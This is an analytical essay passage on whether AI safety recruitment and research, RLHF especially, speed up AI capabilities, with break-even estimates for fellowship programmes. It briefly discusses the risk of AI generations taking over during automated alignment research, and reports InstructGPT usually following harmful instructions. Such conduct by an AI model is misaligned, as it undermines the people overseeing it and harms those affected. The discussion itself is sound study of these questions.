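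Published research makes the share look larger. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, identified 1,178 papers on safety and reliability among 9,439 on generative AI, or about 12%. But they included papers from six universities as well as five companies. Papers are also a poor guide to how employees spend their time. A company that publishes its safety work and keeps its best capabilities work secret will look more safety-minded than it is. DeepMind has delayed some commercially sensitive papers by six months. *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?*, which used a language model to sort research by title, warns that a post on a company's website isn't comparable with an entry in an index of papers.

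If about 200 of the 373 people in Olson's count were at OpenAI, Anthropic had at most 170 or so full-time safety staff in March 2026, and probably fewer because the count also includes DeepMind. Amodei says that "many" of several thousand recruits came because of a responsible practice. Unless "many" means fewer than 170, some of those people, and probably most, must be doing other work. They may be training models, running data centres or selling subscriptions. This is the best evidence that concern about safety supplies labour for capabilities, and the fellowship surveys don't reach these recruits.

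### The case against taking the job

In *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research* (February 2024), Remmelt Ellen argues that even safety researchers do harm by working at DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. He gives four reasons. First, he thinks safety researchers can't catch up while their colleagues keep making models larger and connecting them to more of the world. Second, their findings help the company sell its models, and research into dangerous abilities can give other people ideas for building them. Third, managers under competitive pressure can reassign staff to work they never signed up for. Fourth, a company that looks serious about safety finds it easier to recruit idealistic capabilities researchers, lobby politicians and win customers.

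One commenter replied that the first and third reasons could make a safety job useless but not harmful. The last reason could make it harmful, but it seemed to imply that the world would be better off if AI companies spent less on safety, which he found hard to accept without much stronger arguments.

Ellen replied that safety researchers mostly make companies look safer, because he believes nobody can make such general systems safe as fast as companies are scaling them up. The public then feels less need to restrict the companies, and he thinks only restrictions would work. The commenter agreed that this followed from Ellen's premise, but he was more hopeful about the research. He also doubted that investors or regulators could tell a strong safety team from a mediocre one. If they can't, a good researcher who declines to join does little to hurt the company's image. Ellen called this "a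 fair argument" and said he would think about it.

That reply works well for a single researcher but less well against a boycott, since outsiders would certainly notice if a company had no safety team at all. Ellen wanted a collective refusal, and said he would rather see "less talented sketchy-looking people" join the companies while the whole safety community openly refused to endorse them.

### The case for taking it

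The usual defence of working at an AI company is that someone will build advanced AI anyway, so it is better if the company that does has capable safety researchers. Researchers there can study models that outsiders can't use, and they may influence the people building those models. 80,000 Hours adds that they get more computing power and better collaborators, and that some of these jobs reduce risk even if the company as a whole increases it.

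Another commenter on Ellen's post went further and defended taking capabilities jobs. He argued that if a safety-minded engineer turned the job down, someone else would do it about as well but with less concern for safety. He added that such an engineer may learn of projects the safety team never hears about, and that managers may take her concerns more seriously because raising them isn't her job.

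This argument assumes that another hire would do the same work as the engineer but would not share her opinions. That is possible, but 80,000 Hours doubts that people at these companies are so easily replaced. The engineer's opinions may also change. 80,000 Hours warns that colleagues can change people's minds for bad reasons, and that financial incentives to stay can keep them there after they think they should leave. In a later discussion, one participant described a friend who had carefully concluded that his alignment work at OpenAI was good, but within months of quitting was aghast at concerns he had previously dismissed.

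Insiders can also blow the whistle. Ellen said in early 2024 that he knew of no researcher at these companies who had decided to, and asked what they were waiting for. A commenter replied that the models weren't dangerous enough yet, and predicted that people would come forward when the models were.

Later events better support the commenter's view. Several safety-focused employees resigned from OpenAI that spring, and two years later many more people inside the companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*. Politicians paid attention to these people partly because they had worked on the technology. But most of the signatories presumably stayed in their jobs, and their signatures have to be weighed against the rest of their work for their employers.

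### How the advice has changed

80,000 Hours may send more people towards AI jobs than any other career adviser, and it has become warier of AI companies. In 2023 it wrote that "many roles" at these companies had a high potential to reduce risks. In a reply to Ellen in February 2024, it said its job board listed non-safety jobs there because even those could be the best next step for some readers.

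In July 2024, Raemon argued in *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board* that OpenAI had been too manipulative and reckless for organisations like 80,000 Hours to send people there. He also favoured removing Anthropic's jobs, though he thought that case was less clear. The board's manager replied that he too had lost confidence in OpenAI, and that the board now listed only OpenAI's security and direct safety roles. He wouldn't remove those because he thought preventing the theft of OpenAI's models was good for the world, however reckless the company was. He also said that a listing was not an endorsement. Critics answered that readers would treat it as one, which seems likely for a board that once described its jobs as "handpicked".

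A month later 80,000 Hours published a revised guide, saying the past year's events had made it more concerned about these jobs. The guide changed "many roles" to "some roles" and gave its recommendation as "it's complicated". 80,000 Hours now considers it a reasonable but not decisive rule of thumb to avoid work that mainly speeds up progress towards transformative AI. By November 2026 its job board listed 39 roles at Anthropic and 28 each at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, all in safety, policy and security.

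Over the same period, 80,000 Hours has pushed more of its readers towards AI. In *Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026), the board's manager announced that it would stop listing mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change because AI had become an "all-hands-on-deck situation". The board kept junior jobs in those fields, partly in the hope that people would later use their new skills to work on AI. About 88% of the board's users were already clicking only or mostly on AI jobs.

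The stricter listings probably keep some readers out of capabilities work, but they affect only the first application. The board listed 95 roles at the three companies, and popular safety jobs attract hundreds of applicants. An applicant Anthropic rejects for its alignment team can find its other vacancies on the company's website.

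## Whether safety research speeds up capabilities

Surveys that count how many recruits work on safety are only useful if safety work does not advance capabilities. When it does, the gain is called spillover, and if there is a lot of it, every safety hire is partly a capabilities hire. Eight MATS alumni work in safety for every one who works in capabilities. If a safety researcher adds a tenth as much to capabilities as a capabilities researcher does (an invented figure), those eight together add 80% as much as the one.

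Some safety researchers think their work also speeds up capabilities. *What just happened?* quotes Geoffrey Irving, who helped start DeepMind's first large language model, explaining why he left to join the UK's AI Security Institute. He wrote that technical safety work inside AI companies improves safety and also speeds up AI. He thought the benefits often outweighed the risks, but he was uneasy relying on that argument. Sam Marks of Anthropic thinks alignment work can hardly avoid making AI more valuable, because many of the faults customers notice are alignment faults. He publishes less than he used to, partly because publishing work that makes models more valuable would mean arguing with colleagues who worry about helping competitors.

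### How reinforcement learning from human feedback works

The best-documented case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers people prefer. OpenAI used it to turn GPT-3, which predicts the next word of a text, into InstructGPT, which follows instructions. When researchers asked both models in French for a story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, InstructGPT wrote one, while GPT-3 replied with ideas for other stories.

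Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe three steps:

1. A team of about 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This is called supervised fine-tuning.
2. The contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each of many other prompts. The researchers used the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, which gives every answer a score. The gap between two scores represents the log odds that a person will prefer the higher-scoring answer, so a gap of 1 means a preference about 73% of the time.
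3. The first model answered more prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and the training software adjusted the first model to score higher. A penalty kept it close to the supervised version, because a model under enough pressure will find answers that score well without being good.

The third step took less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3. Yet raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that RLHF made models more helpful than a hundredfold increase in size did.

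The method also made the model safer in some ways. On tasks where the answer should come only from a supplied text, InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. InstructGPT was less toxic than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful, but much more toxic when asked to be toxic, and it usually followed harmful instructions.

RLHF lowered GPT-3's scores on several standard tests of reading and translation, though the researchers recovered most of the loss by mixing in some of the original training. The method mainly made the model's existing abilities easier to use, so much of the spillover from such methods comes through the revenue from a better product.

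### From a safety project to ChatGPT

Paul Christiano, who led much of the early work on RLHF, expected human ratings to fail eventually because people can't reliably judge work they don't understand. He intended RLHF as a foundation for methods in which AI helps people judge, such as debate, where AI systems argue opposing sides. But Christiano (2023) recalls in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that most machine-learning researchers doubted even the simple version was affordable, so he set out to show that it was. Dario Amodei, then his manager at OpenAI, persuaded him to use ratings from real people instead of simulated ones.

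Richard Ngo complains that the better methods more or less never arrived. Marks defends the order of work, arguing that without a simple method for comparison, nobody could tell whether debate was adding anything. A commenter on Ngo's essay pointed out that Eliezer Yudkowsky had praised a later paper in the series, which measured how the method breaks down under pressure. Ngo said this moved him somewhat towards seeing RLHF as a reasonable bet that turned out badly.

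ChatGPT inherited techniques from InstructGPT and much of its code from WebGPT, an OpenAI system that browsed the internet. John Schulman, who worked on WebGPT, presented it partly as an alignment project, on the theory that being able to look things up would make a model more honest. According to Ngo, this framing attracted several researchers who cared about alignment. A member of the team later described ChatGPT to him as "WebGPT minus the Web".

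### Would ordinary supervised training have done as well?

Christiano thinks RLHF had little to do with ChatGPT's success. He thinks ChatGPT succeeded because anyone could easily talk to it and because the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become. A version trained only to imitate good conversations would, he thinks, have had much the same effect. In comparisons he had seen of two earlier OpenAI models, one with full RLHF and one without, the difference was real but modest. He also thinks someone else, such as Schulman, would have developed RLHF before long.

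Oliver Habryka replied to Christiano in the discussion under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He called RLHF the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. Christiano disputed this because OpenAI had also improved the underlying model. Habryka argued that RLHF gave OpenAI finer control over what the model would say, including on controversial subjects, and that the lack of such control had been the main problem with earlier chatbots. He didn't find Schulman a convincing example of an independent inventor, because Schulman too was partly motivated by safety. Habryka wanted an example of a company that had adopted RLHF with no connection to Christiano's circle.

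Ngo sides with Habryka and cites the result that a small model beat a large one. He mistakenly adds in brackets that the large model had been through supervised fine-tuning, which would come close to refuting Christiano if it were true. The 175-billion-parameter model that lost was plain GPT-3, and it lost with or without worked examples in its prompt. Ouyang and colleagues did train a supervised model of the same size, but they used it as the baseline for scoring all the others. The small InstructGPT had been through both supervised training and RLHF, so we can't tell from its win over plain GPT-3 which of the two caused the improvement.

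In the InstructGPT paper, raters preferred the full-sized model to the supervised baseline about 73% of the time, so RLHF added a good deal to supervised training. Beth Barnes of METR suggested that this result was flattering because InstructGPT had been trained on the preferences of the people who judged it, and Ngo conceded that this might shrink the advantage a lot. Raters who had supplied none of the training data liked InstructGPT about as much, which somewhat eases the concern. But raters' preferences between two answers are weak evidence that RLHF drew a hundred million users to ChatGPT.

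Habryka and Ngo also point to Sydney, the chatbot that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in early 2023. It became notorious for unhinged replies, and they believe Microsoft trained it without RLHF. This is weak evidence, partly because Habryka was relying on an outsider's guess about its training. Sydney also repeated itself in ways that other models without RLHF did not, which suggests that Microsoft had trained it badly. And it read web pages, so users could plant text there to provoke it.

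One commenter guessed that RLHF does little to improve a model's good answers but prevents many of its worst ones. That would explain much of the disagreement, because Christiano was comparing performance on similar tasks, whereas a large company deciding whether to release a chatbot worries about answers bad enough to be reported in newspapers.

The two men's estimates were closer than their argument suggests. Habryka estimated that ChatGPT drew about $10 billion of extra investment into AI, and guessed that it brought AGI forward by 8 to 16 weeks. Christiano guessed 1 to 4 weeks. Habryka credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's effect, which would be at least 4 to 8 weeks. Christiano thinks his own work at OpenAI, including some on early language models, sped up AI development by only days.

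OpenAI could have settled the main point in 2022 by training two copies of the same model on the same conversations, applying RLHF to only one, and assigning users to them at random. If just as many people had kept using the copy without RLHF, Christiano would be right. Internal tests from the months before the launch would be the next best evidence, particularly if they show managers rejecting a version because of its answers. Neither the experiment nor the internal tests would show how soon someone else would have developed RLHF.

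### The same method at DeepMind and Anthropic

DeepMind built its own RLHF chatbot, Sparrow, in 2022. Irving, who led the project, had worked on RLHF at OpenAI, so Sparrow isn't the independent case Habryka wanted. The paper presented Sparrow as a way to improve alignment, and according to Ngo it became important to Gemini's development. Demis Hassabis had expected the method to be too simple to work, but he later said, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot." His statement is one of the better pieces of evidence for Habryka's side because he had no stake in the argument between Christiano and Habryka.

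Anthropic's first paper described a general assistant meant to be helpful, honest and harmless, and a later one described training such an assistant with RLHF. Ngo objects that the researchers invented the assistant to have something to align, rather than making an existing product safer, and that it became the predecessor of Claude. They built it because alignment researchers had lacked a capable general-purpose system to study. That is a good reason for doing the research, but building the assistant also made the research very hard to distinguish from product development.

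### Does early progress prevent a later jump?

Christiano's other defence is that holding progress back leads to a sudden burst later, an argument also familiar from debates about pauses. Researchers call the unused potential, such as a large stock of chips, an overhang. He argues that if researchers hold back a technique like RLHF, people will underestimate AI for longer and then rush to catch up. He would also rather the first transformative AI system cost $10 billion to train than $1 billion, because a field that already spends heavily has less room to increase its spending suddenly.

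On this argument, AI arrives sooner, but progress is then slower at the stage when AI is most dangerous, which is also when Christiano expects safety researchers to learn the most. Suppose, with invented numbers, that computing power doubles every year, that progress is proportional to it, and that the dangerous stage would otherwise last 12 months. If a technique makes that stage start two months earlier, it starts with 11% less computing power and lasts about 13 months. Researchers lose two months before the stage and gain one during it. That could be a good trade if they learn more from one month with nearly dangerous systems than from two months with weak ones.

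It stops being a good trade if the early progress attracts investment in chips. In this example, about 12% more computing power would cancel the gain. ChatGPT probably did a lot to attract such investment, so the argument works poorly for RLHF if Habryka is right that RLHF was important to ChatGPT. If Christiano is right that it hardly mattered, RLHF can't have done much to correct the public's underestimate of AI either.

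Ngo calls the underlying assumption a "bottleneck of the gaps". The argument works only if some other ingredient of AI holds back progress later, but safety-minded people have found reasons to speed up algorithms, investment, public understanding and even chip production, so hardly anything is left to be the bottleneck. He adds that many of them now expect AI to improve its own software explosively without needing more chips. One commenter replied that even such an explosion would be slower if it happened earlier, on fewer chips. Marks finds most of Christiano's other reasoning solid in retrospect but thinks the arguments about overhangs look bad or half-baked.

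Critics of RLHF have also overstated their case. *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* argues that a small advance made early has large consequences later because progress compounds. A commenter pointed out that this is false for simple exponential growth. If capabilities double every year, a discovery that makes models 10% more capable brings every later milestone forward by about seven weeks, whether the discovery comes in 2017 or 2027.

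Early advances matter more if the growth rate rises as AI improves. On a hyperbolic curve, where growth is proportional to the square of the current level, a 10% advance saves about 11 months when ten years remain and about two months when two years remain. Ngo notes that Christiano expects AI to speed up AI research gradually, which makes some compounding likely, though nobody in the exchange worked out how much.

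### What safety benchmarks can show

Researchers have also compared the scores of many models to see whether safety and capability are linked in general. *Safetywashing* found that about half of the safety benchmarks it tested were highly correlated with general capabilities, including benchmarks for the kind of human preferences that RLHF targets, according to a summary by one of its researchers under *What just happened?*. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) warns that a company can therefore build a bigger model and present the higher score as progress on safety.

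Newer results are less clear. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) examined four benchmarks for AI agents. After adjusting for the models' general knowledge, they found no further link between scores on the three broadest safety tests and success at practical tasks. But those three tests covered only 18 models, too few to rule out a real link. Scores on two of the tests had seemed negatively correlated across seven models (−0.64), but the pattern disappeared with 18 (+0.02).

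Safety scores also often disagree with one another. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks and found that those meant to test the same capability ranked models in similar orders, but benchmarks for refusing harmful requests, detecting unsafe content or avoiding bias often showed little agreement or ranked models in opposite orders. Safety may consist of several unrelated things, so this disagreement doesn't prove the tests are bad. Safety may also depend on how capable a model is. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) notes that GPT-5 might count as less safe than GPT-2 simply because GPT-2 couldn't help anyone design a weapon.

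These comparisons can show whether more capable models get better safety scores, but not whether safety work spills over into capability. Measuring that spillover requires training the same model with and without a safety technique, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. There is at least some evidence that safety can improve separately from capability. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) reports that safety-specific training reduced AI agents' vulnerability considerably more than general improvements in capability would predict.

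### Which kinds of safety research spill over most

Training methods such as RLHF probably have the most spillover, since they directly change how a product behaves. They are also the safety work that companies would most likely do anyway. Marks says companies can often assign alignment work that improves a product to researchers who aren't mainly motivated by safety. A safety researcher who does this work may therefore free a colleague to work on capabilities, even if the research itself has no spillover.

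One commenter on Ngo's essay concluded that commercially useful safety work is probably worse than useless, because companies will solve the problems that embarrass them or cost them money anyway, and solving those problems early only speeds up development. A second commenter replied that a problem can be obvious enough for a company to work on but not obvious enough for the world to wait for a solution. Some early work on such problems would then still be worthwhile, though less so than the researchers doing it might hope.

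Scalable oversight, which means supervising AI on work that people can't easily check, is safety research that could also speed up capabilities. AI companies need a way to grade such work to train models to do it, and Ngo expects this grading to be the next big bottleneck for capabilities. He fears the research will be good enough to provide training data for today's models but not to control much stronger ones.

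Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. Explaining a model doesn't make it more capable, although the explanation could suggest a better design. Ngo admires some of Anthropic's early work, but Marks says many interpretability researchers think their field is full of shoddy work and illusory progress. Interpretability may do little to speed up capabilities partly because few of its findings are useful for anything yet.

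Evaluations, which test what a model can do or is inclined to do, carry a modest risk of speeding up capabilities, because a good test of an ability gives developers a target to train towards. But evaluations can also slow development. Tests of an unreleased model's skill at cyberattacks contributed to OpenAI's training pause in August 2026.

Theoretical work, such as research into what it means for a system to have goals, probably has the least spillover, since it is furthest from any product. Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, was still worried enough to keep its research secret by default. Theorists, however, get little feedback from working systems. Ngo thinks several theorists are making very important progress, while Marks thinks Ngo is overconfident in his ability to recognise it.

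### Automating safety research

The hardest case is AI that does safety research itself. Ngo says Anthropic has been pushing hard to develop this, and he considers it almost the same as automating capabilities research. Both involve thinking of experiments, writing code and interpreting results. He thinks that if companies had tried this a few years earlier, it could easily have led them to invent reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Someone could have called that work an alignment project, because better reasoning would have helped with alignment research.

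As Marks describes it, the case for automation requires that each generation of AI not take over, and that it be useful and honest enough to help people make the next generation safe. He thinks every small improvement in these respects matters. Much of the help he wants is with tasks that have no checkable answer, such as investigating an incident and writing an accurate report on it. AI could have turned out to be excellent at checkable tasks but nearly useless at these.

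Ngo replies that nobody can reliably tell how close a model is to taking over, so the plan would appear to be working until it failed. A researcher formerly on OpenAI's reinforcement learning team commented that making models better at conceptual research so that they can help with alignment is a very tenuous way to do good, and wished people would stop working on it.

Ngo's claim about spillover is hard to dispute for coding and running experiments, where an AI system needs the same skills for safety research as for capabilities research. It is less certain for incident reports, though the judgement needed to write a good one would be useful in any research. How much automation speeds up capabilities therefore depends heavily on how companies divide their computing power between the two kinds of work. Anthropic's 14-day waiting period covers only capabilities research, so the company could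 presumably use a new model for alignment research during those two weeks, though it will have to decide which projects count as alignment.

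## How the effects add up

The break-even ratio is the number of new safety researchers per new capabilities researcher at which a recruitment effort does as much good as harm. If one person training larger models undid the work of twenty safety researchers, the ratio would be twenty, and a fellowship that led to eight safety jobs for every capabilities job would do more harm than good.

### A simple model of the ratio

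Ryan Carey, a safety researcher, proposed a way to add up the effects. In his model, *s* is the total of everyone's contributions to safety, and *c* is the total of everyone's contributions to capabilities. Carey assumes that things go well if *s* is greater than *c*/*k*, where *k* is an unknown constant. Under that assumption, the chance of a good outcome depends only on the ratio of *s* to *c*, and a higher ratio makes a good outcome more likely.

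A person therefore helps whenever their work is more weighted towards safety than the world's. If 3% of all work on AI goes to safety, the world's ratio of safety to capabilities work is about 1 to 32, so a project that is half safety and half capabilities improves it considerably. Carey concluded that the typical safety researcher should worry a little less about spillover and a little more about how much their safety work achieves. He made an exception for work that could start a wider trend, such as OpenAI's experiments with very large amounts of computing power.

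A commenter on Bergal's post about capacity-building applied similar reasoning to MATS. The commenter's made-up example starts with 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers. A programme that adds 500 people to each group changes the ratio from 10:1 to 7:1. On this view, a fellowship does good even if half its graduates go into capabilities research.

That is a good reason to doubt the model. One critic pointed out that if the average contributor does a lot of harm, someone slightly better than average may still do harm. The test also gets easier to pass as the situation gets worse. If AI companies doubled their capabilities staff, a fellowship could send them twice as many people for each safety researcher it produced and still break even.

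Another reply was that the comparison should cover all the work done before dangerous AI arrives, especially in the futures where one person's work could make a difference. If governments and companies put 30% of their effort into safety shortly before then, a project would have to beat a ratio of 3 to 7, which is much harder than beating 1 to 32.

### Kidd's two estimates

Ryan Kidd of MATS has estimated the break-even ratio twice. In *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns* (2023), he wrote that one more median MATS scholar working on safety was worth adding 5 to 10 median capabilities researchers. His reasons were that most capabilities researchers "do pointless stuff like image generation" and that safety had more easy discoveries left to make.

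In the discussion under Bergal's post three years later, he wrote that the "net-neutral ratio" of new median safety researchers to capabilities researchers was "probably closer to 1:100 (though I think 1:10 isn't crazy)". He gave no calculation. At those ratios, MATS would break even with 100 or 10 alumni in capabilities for each one in safety. Kidd's data show one in capabilities for every eight in safety, so MATS would do much better than break even on either figure.

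Both estimates are about median researchers, and research output is very uneven. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) makes a related criticism of standard economic models of research, which treat effort as a single quantity. These models imply that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. If one recruit in a thousand is as good a researcher as Radford, the median recruit is a poor guide to the whole group's effect on AI progress.

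### Are the two sides in the same race?

A more basic objection to Carey's model is that progress in safety and progress in capabilities aren't directly comparable. One critic imagined 10,000 safety researchers and 100 capabilities researchers, and said the 100 could still kill everyone before the 10,000 had a plan. Capabilities researchers only have to succeed once, and if the safety researchers' main finding is that something is too dangerous to build, others may build it anyway.

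Nate Soares illustrates how this could happen with an example in which solving alignment takes 1,000 person-years of research. Many people can do 900 of those years in parallel, but the other 100 consist of four problems that each take 25 years, however many people help. If AGI is 26 years away, bringing it forward by two years is fatal because it leaves too little time to solve those four problems, even if the speedup gets all 900 years of the other research done.

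If safety research is like that, no ratio of recruits makes up for a large loss of time. But Soares's example depends on the two-year loss, and a few extra people may not speed up capabilities research that much, because it has slow steps of its own. So the objection is a good reason to ask how much sooner the recruits would make AI arrive, instead of comparing the number of recruits on each side.

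### What one more researcher adds to speed

Soon after ChatGPT came out, Paul Christiano guessed in a LessWrong comment that 10% more people working on capabilities would speed up progress by perhaps 3%. He expected the effect to be less than proportional because researchers get in one another's way and because progress also depends on computing power. He called this a rough argument and told readers to look at the facts of each case.

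*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule for checking Christiano's guess. If a company divides its research budget efficiently, the share it spends on an input is roughly the percentage by which research effort rises when that input rises by 1%. The paper cites a 2024 estimate that researchers' salaries were about a third of the cost of training a model. By this rule, 10% more researchers would produce about 3.2% more research effort, very close to Christiano's guess.

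When research effort increases, the speed of AI development probably rises by less. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) points out that a second factory can double output by copying the first, but a second research team that copies the first is mostly wasted. The return on extra researchers depends on how well a company can divide the work, and Trammell says hardly anyone has studied this. But he thinks a shortage of researchers and other inputs has usually held technology back more than the difficulty of coordinating them.

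Christiano's figure could also be too low. In a discussion of computing bottlenecks, one commenter guessed that Anthropic would progress 1.5 times as fast with twice the researchers, but only 1.18 times as fast with twice the chips. Yet Anthropic spends more on chips than on staff. If the commenter is right, the company isn't dividing its budget efficiently, the spending rule understates the value of staff, and 10% more researchers would speed up progress by almost 6%.

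Better data might settle this, but the best attempt so far has not. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated how easily AI companies can replace computing power with research labour. In their first model the two were strong substitutes, which means an extra researcher adds a lot. In their second, which accounted for experiments growing as models do, they were strong complements, so an extra researcher may add almost nothing if there are no spare chips to run experiments on. They had only limited data on wages and research computing, and Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

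All these estimates use data or intuitions from before AI wrote much of the companies' code. In July 2026, as Cunningham and colleagues note, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. This shift could make an extra human either more or less valuable.

In Tadepalli's model, research consists of many tasks that must all get done, some of which AI can do. If AI labour gets cheaper but can't do any new tasks, humans become the bottleneck and each one matters more, but each matters less as AI learns to do more of the tasks. For example, if AI supplies ten times as much labour as the human staff, his formula implies that 1% more humans would raise research output by about 0.8% when AI can do half the tasks, but by only about 0.1% when it can do nine-tenths. The model leaves out the computing power that experiments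 need, so these figures are too high if chips are scarce.

Christiano's 3% therefore still looks like a reasonable middle value, with plausible figures running from about 1% to 6%.

### A worked example

Suppose 80 of 90 recruits go into safety and the other 10 into capabilities, the industry has 10,000 capabilities researchers, and some dangerous milestone is three years away. These numbers are illustrative, though the split is close to Kidd's.

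The ten recruits add 0.1% to the capabilities staff. By Christiano's estimate, that speeds up progress by about 0.03%. Three years is 26,280 hours, so the milestone arrives about eight hours sooner.

If advocates delayed the same milestone by six weeks, that would offset the effect of about 128 such groups. But if advocacy had caused the founding of a company that brought the milestone forward by a year, that would equal the effect of about 1,100 groups. MATS's 446 fellows amount to roughly five groups, which would bring the milestone forward by about a day and a half.

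Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

| Assumption changed | How much sooner the milestone arrives | Groups offset by a six-week delay |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 8 hours | 128 |
| 15 of the 90 go into capabilities | 12 hours | 85 |
| 45 of the 90 go into capabilities | 35 hours | 28 |
| Only 2,000 capabilities researchers affect the milestone | 39 hours | 26 |
| Twice the staff means 1.5 times the speed | 15 hours | 66 |
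| 10% more staff adds only 1% to speed | 3 hours | 384 |
| The industry's staff triples every year | 2 hours | 438 |
| Each capabilities recruit does the work of ten | 79 hours | 13 |

The row about growing staff may be the most realistic. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, so ten people soon become a much smaller share of the total. The example also assumes that none of the ten would have worked on capabilities without the programme. If half of them would have, the effect falls from eight hours to four.

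Pessimistic assumptions compound, though. If half of the recruits go into capabilities, each does the work of ten people, only 2,000 other people matter, and doubling the staff makes work 1.5 times as fast, then one group brings the milestone forward by about four months. I don't know of anyone who believes all four assumptions, but an effect from recruitment can't be ruled out.

AI speeding up AI research need not change the example much. Cunningham and colleagues estimated in September 2026 that this feedback wasn't yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration by itself. In Tadepalli's simulations a month later, which held chips and human staff fixed, it was strong enough 49% of the time. But if the recruits speed up every stage of a three-year path by 0.03%, they save eight hours whether progress is steady or explosive. Feedback would change the answer mainly if it made the milestone arrive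 sooner or made human researchers less important.

### Rare events decide the sum

A few unusual events affect the speed of AI development far more than the careers of ordinary recruits do. A group with a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing a founder who brings the milestone forward by a year speeds it up by almost nine hours in expectation, which is more than the ten ordinary capabilities recruits do. The same chance of producing someone who secures a six-week delay pushes the milestone back by only one hour.

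Christiano similarly thinks that where safety-minded people sped up AI, they did it almost entirely by deciding to spend heavily on bigger models, above all GPT-3, when the rest of the field preferred clever ideas. He distinguishes this from safety research that happens to help capabilities, because the people who trained GPT-3 were trying to make a large advance.

The delays are easy to overstate. In Lifland's model, Anthropic's six-week postponement amounted to a delay of only two or three days, so it would offset six to nine groups of recruits, rather than the 128 that a full six-week delay would offset.

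Growth in computing power is one reason for the difference. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) describes a scenario in which a company normally uses half of its computing power for capabilities research. If the company starts a year late, it has so many more chips that it can follow the same path at the same pace with only an eighth of its computing power. If it still uses half, it makes up some of the lost year.

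If research computing quadruples every year and each quadrupling doubles the speed of research, stopping all research for six weeks now would delay a milestone three years away by only about five days. The same growth shrinks the effect of the ten recruits from eight hours to about three, so the six-week stop would offset about 40 such groups. A six-week stop just before the milestone would delay it by nearly six weeks. Advocates who want the most delay from limited political influence should therefore save much of it for later, if they can tell when the milestone is close.

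Companies that make early advances also bring the milestone forward by less than their lead. Christiano guessed that making AI look a year more advanced today would speed up the overall timeline by about half a year, because chips, investment and training people all take time. A founding counts as 1,100 groups only if it moves the milestone itself by a year, which on Christiano's guess would take an early advance of about two years.

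### The other 80 recruits

The 80 safety recruits have not affected the result so far, because the example measures only speed. One way to include them is to compare the research time they add with the time other safety researchers lose. If the milestone comes eight hours sooner, the roughly 600 technical safety researchers in McAleese's count lose about half a person-year in total, while the 80 recruits add 240 person-years over the three years.

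By this measure, one safety recruit offsets about 56 capabilities recruits. That is probably too high, since safety researchers get in one another's way too. If crowding is equally bad on both sides, the figure drops to about 17, which is the ratio of the two workforces and matches the result of Carey's model. Both numbers fall within Kidd's range of 10 to 100, which makes his estimate look less arbitrary.

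Spillover has little effect on this estimate. If each safety recruit also contributes a tenth as much to capabilities as a capabilities researcher does, the group brings the milestone forward by 14 hours instead of 8.

The result depends far more on whether the safety work is useful. Someone who agrees with Remmelt Ellen that safety research can't catch up should count the 240 person-years as worthless, which makes losing even eight hours a net loss. Soares's objection also still applies, because 80 people can't shorten a problem that takes 25 years of steps done in sequence. But losing eight hours is unlikely to prevent anyone from solving a problem that long.

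### Past and future recruitment

The worked example supports Bergal's view that recruitment will speed up AI much less than it once did, at least for ordinary recruits. Ten people joining a field of 100 serious AGI researchers in 2010 would have increased it by 10%, while ten joining a field of 10,000 today would increase it by 0.1%.

A commenter in another discussion added a reason the past effect was so large. Safety-minded people were never a big share of AI researchers, but they were once a big share of those who took AGI seriously, so they had an outsized part in starting the companies that set out to build it. Now that most people at those companies take AGI seriously, persuading one more person changes little.

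Someone replied that many researchers talk about AGI only because it has become respectable. In this person's view, people who think for themselves about where AI is heading still speed it up a great deal by telling everyone else what to build next. The same person argued that Anthropic caught up with its larger rivals partly because its staff took ideas like recursive self-improvement seriously while others found them embarrassing.

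That is a good reason not to judge a programme by its median graduate. Still, a brilliant recruit in 2026 joins an industry with several well-funded companies already trying to automate AI research. Her best idea is probably months ahead of somebody else's, whereas DeepMind's founders may have been years ahead. Bergal's comparison matters more than the history to a donor choosing what to fund now, because that choice can't undo DeepMind's founding.

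### Can anyone do the whole sum?

People can at least estimate how advocacy affects the speed of AI development over three years. It is much harder to tell whether advocacy makes the whole future better, and some philosophers doubt that anyone can answer such questions.

James Lenman gave the classic argument in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000). He imagines a bandit in what is now southern Germany, around 100 BC, who spares a pregnant woman on a whim. The woman is a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler. Almost anything a person does affects who meets whom and which children are born, and those children affect others for the rest of history. So the consequences anyone can foresee are a tiny part of the total. Lenman concluded that total consequences can't be what makes an action right or wrong, since nobody has any idea what they are.

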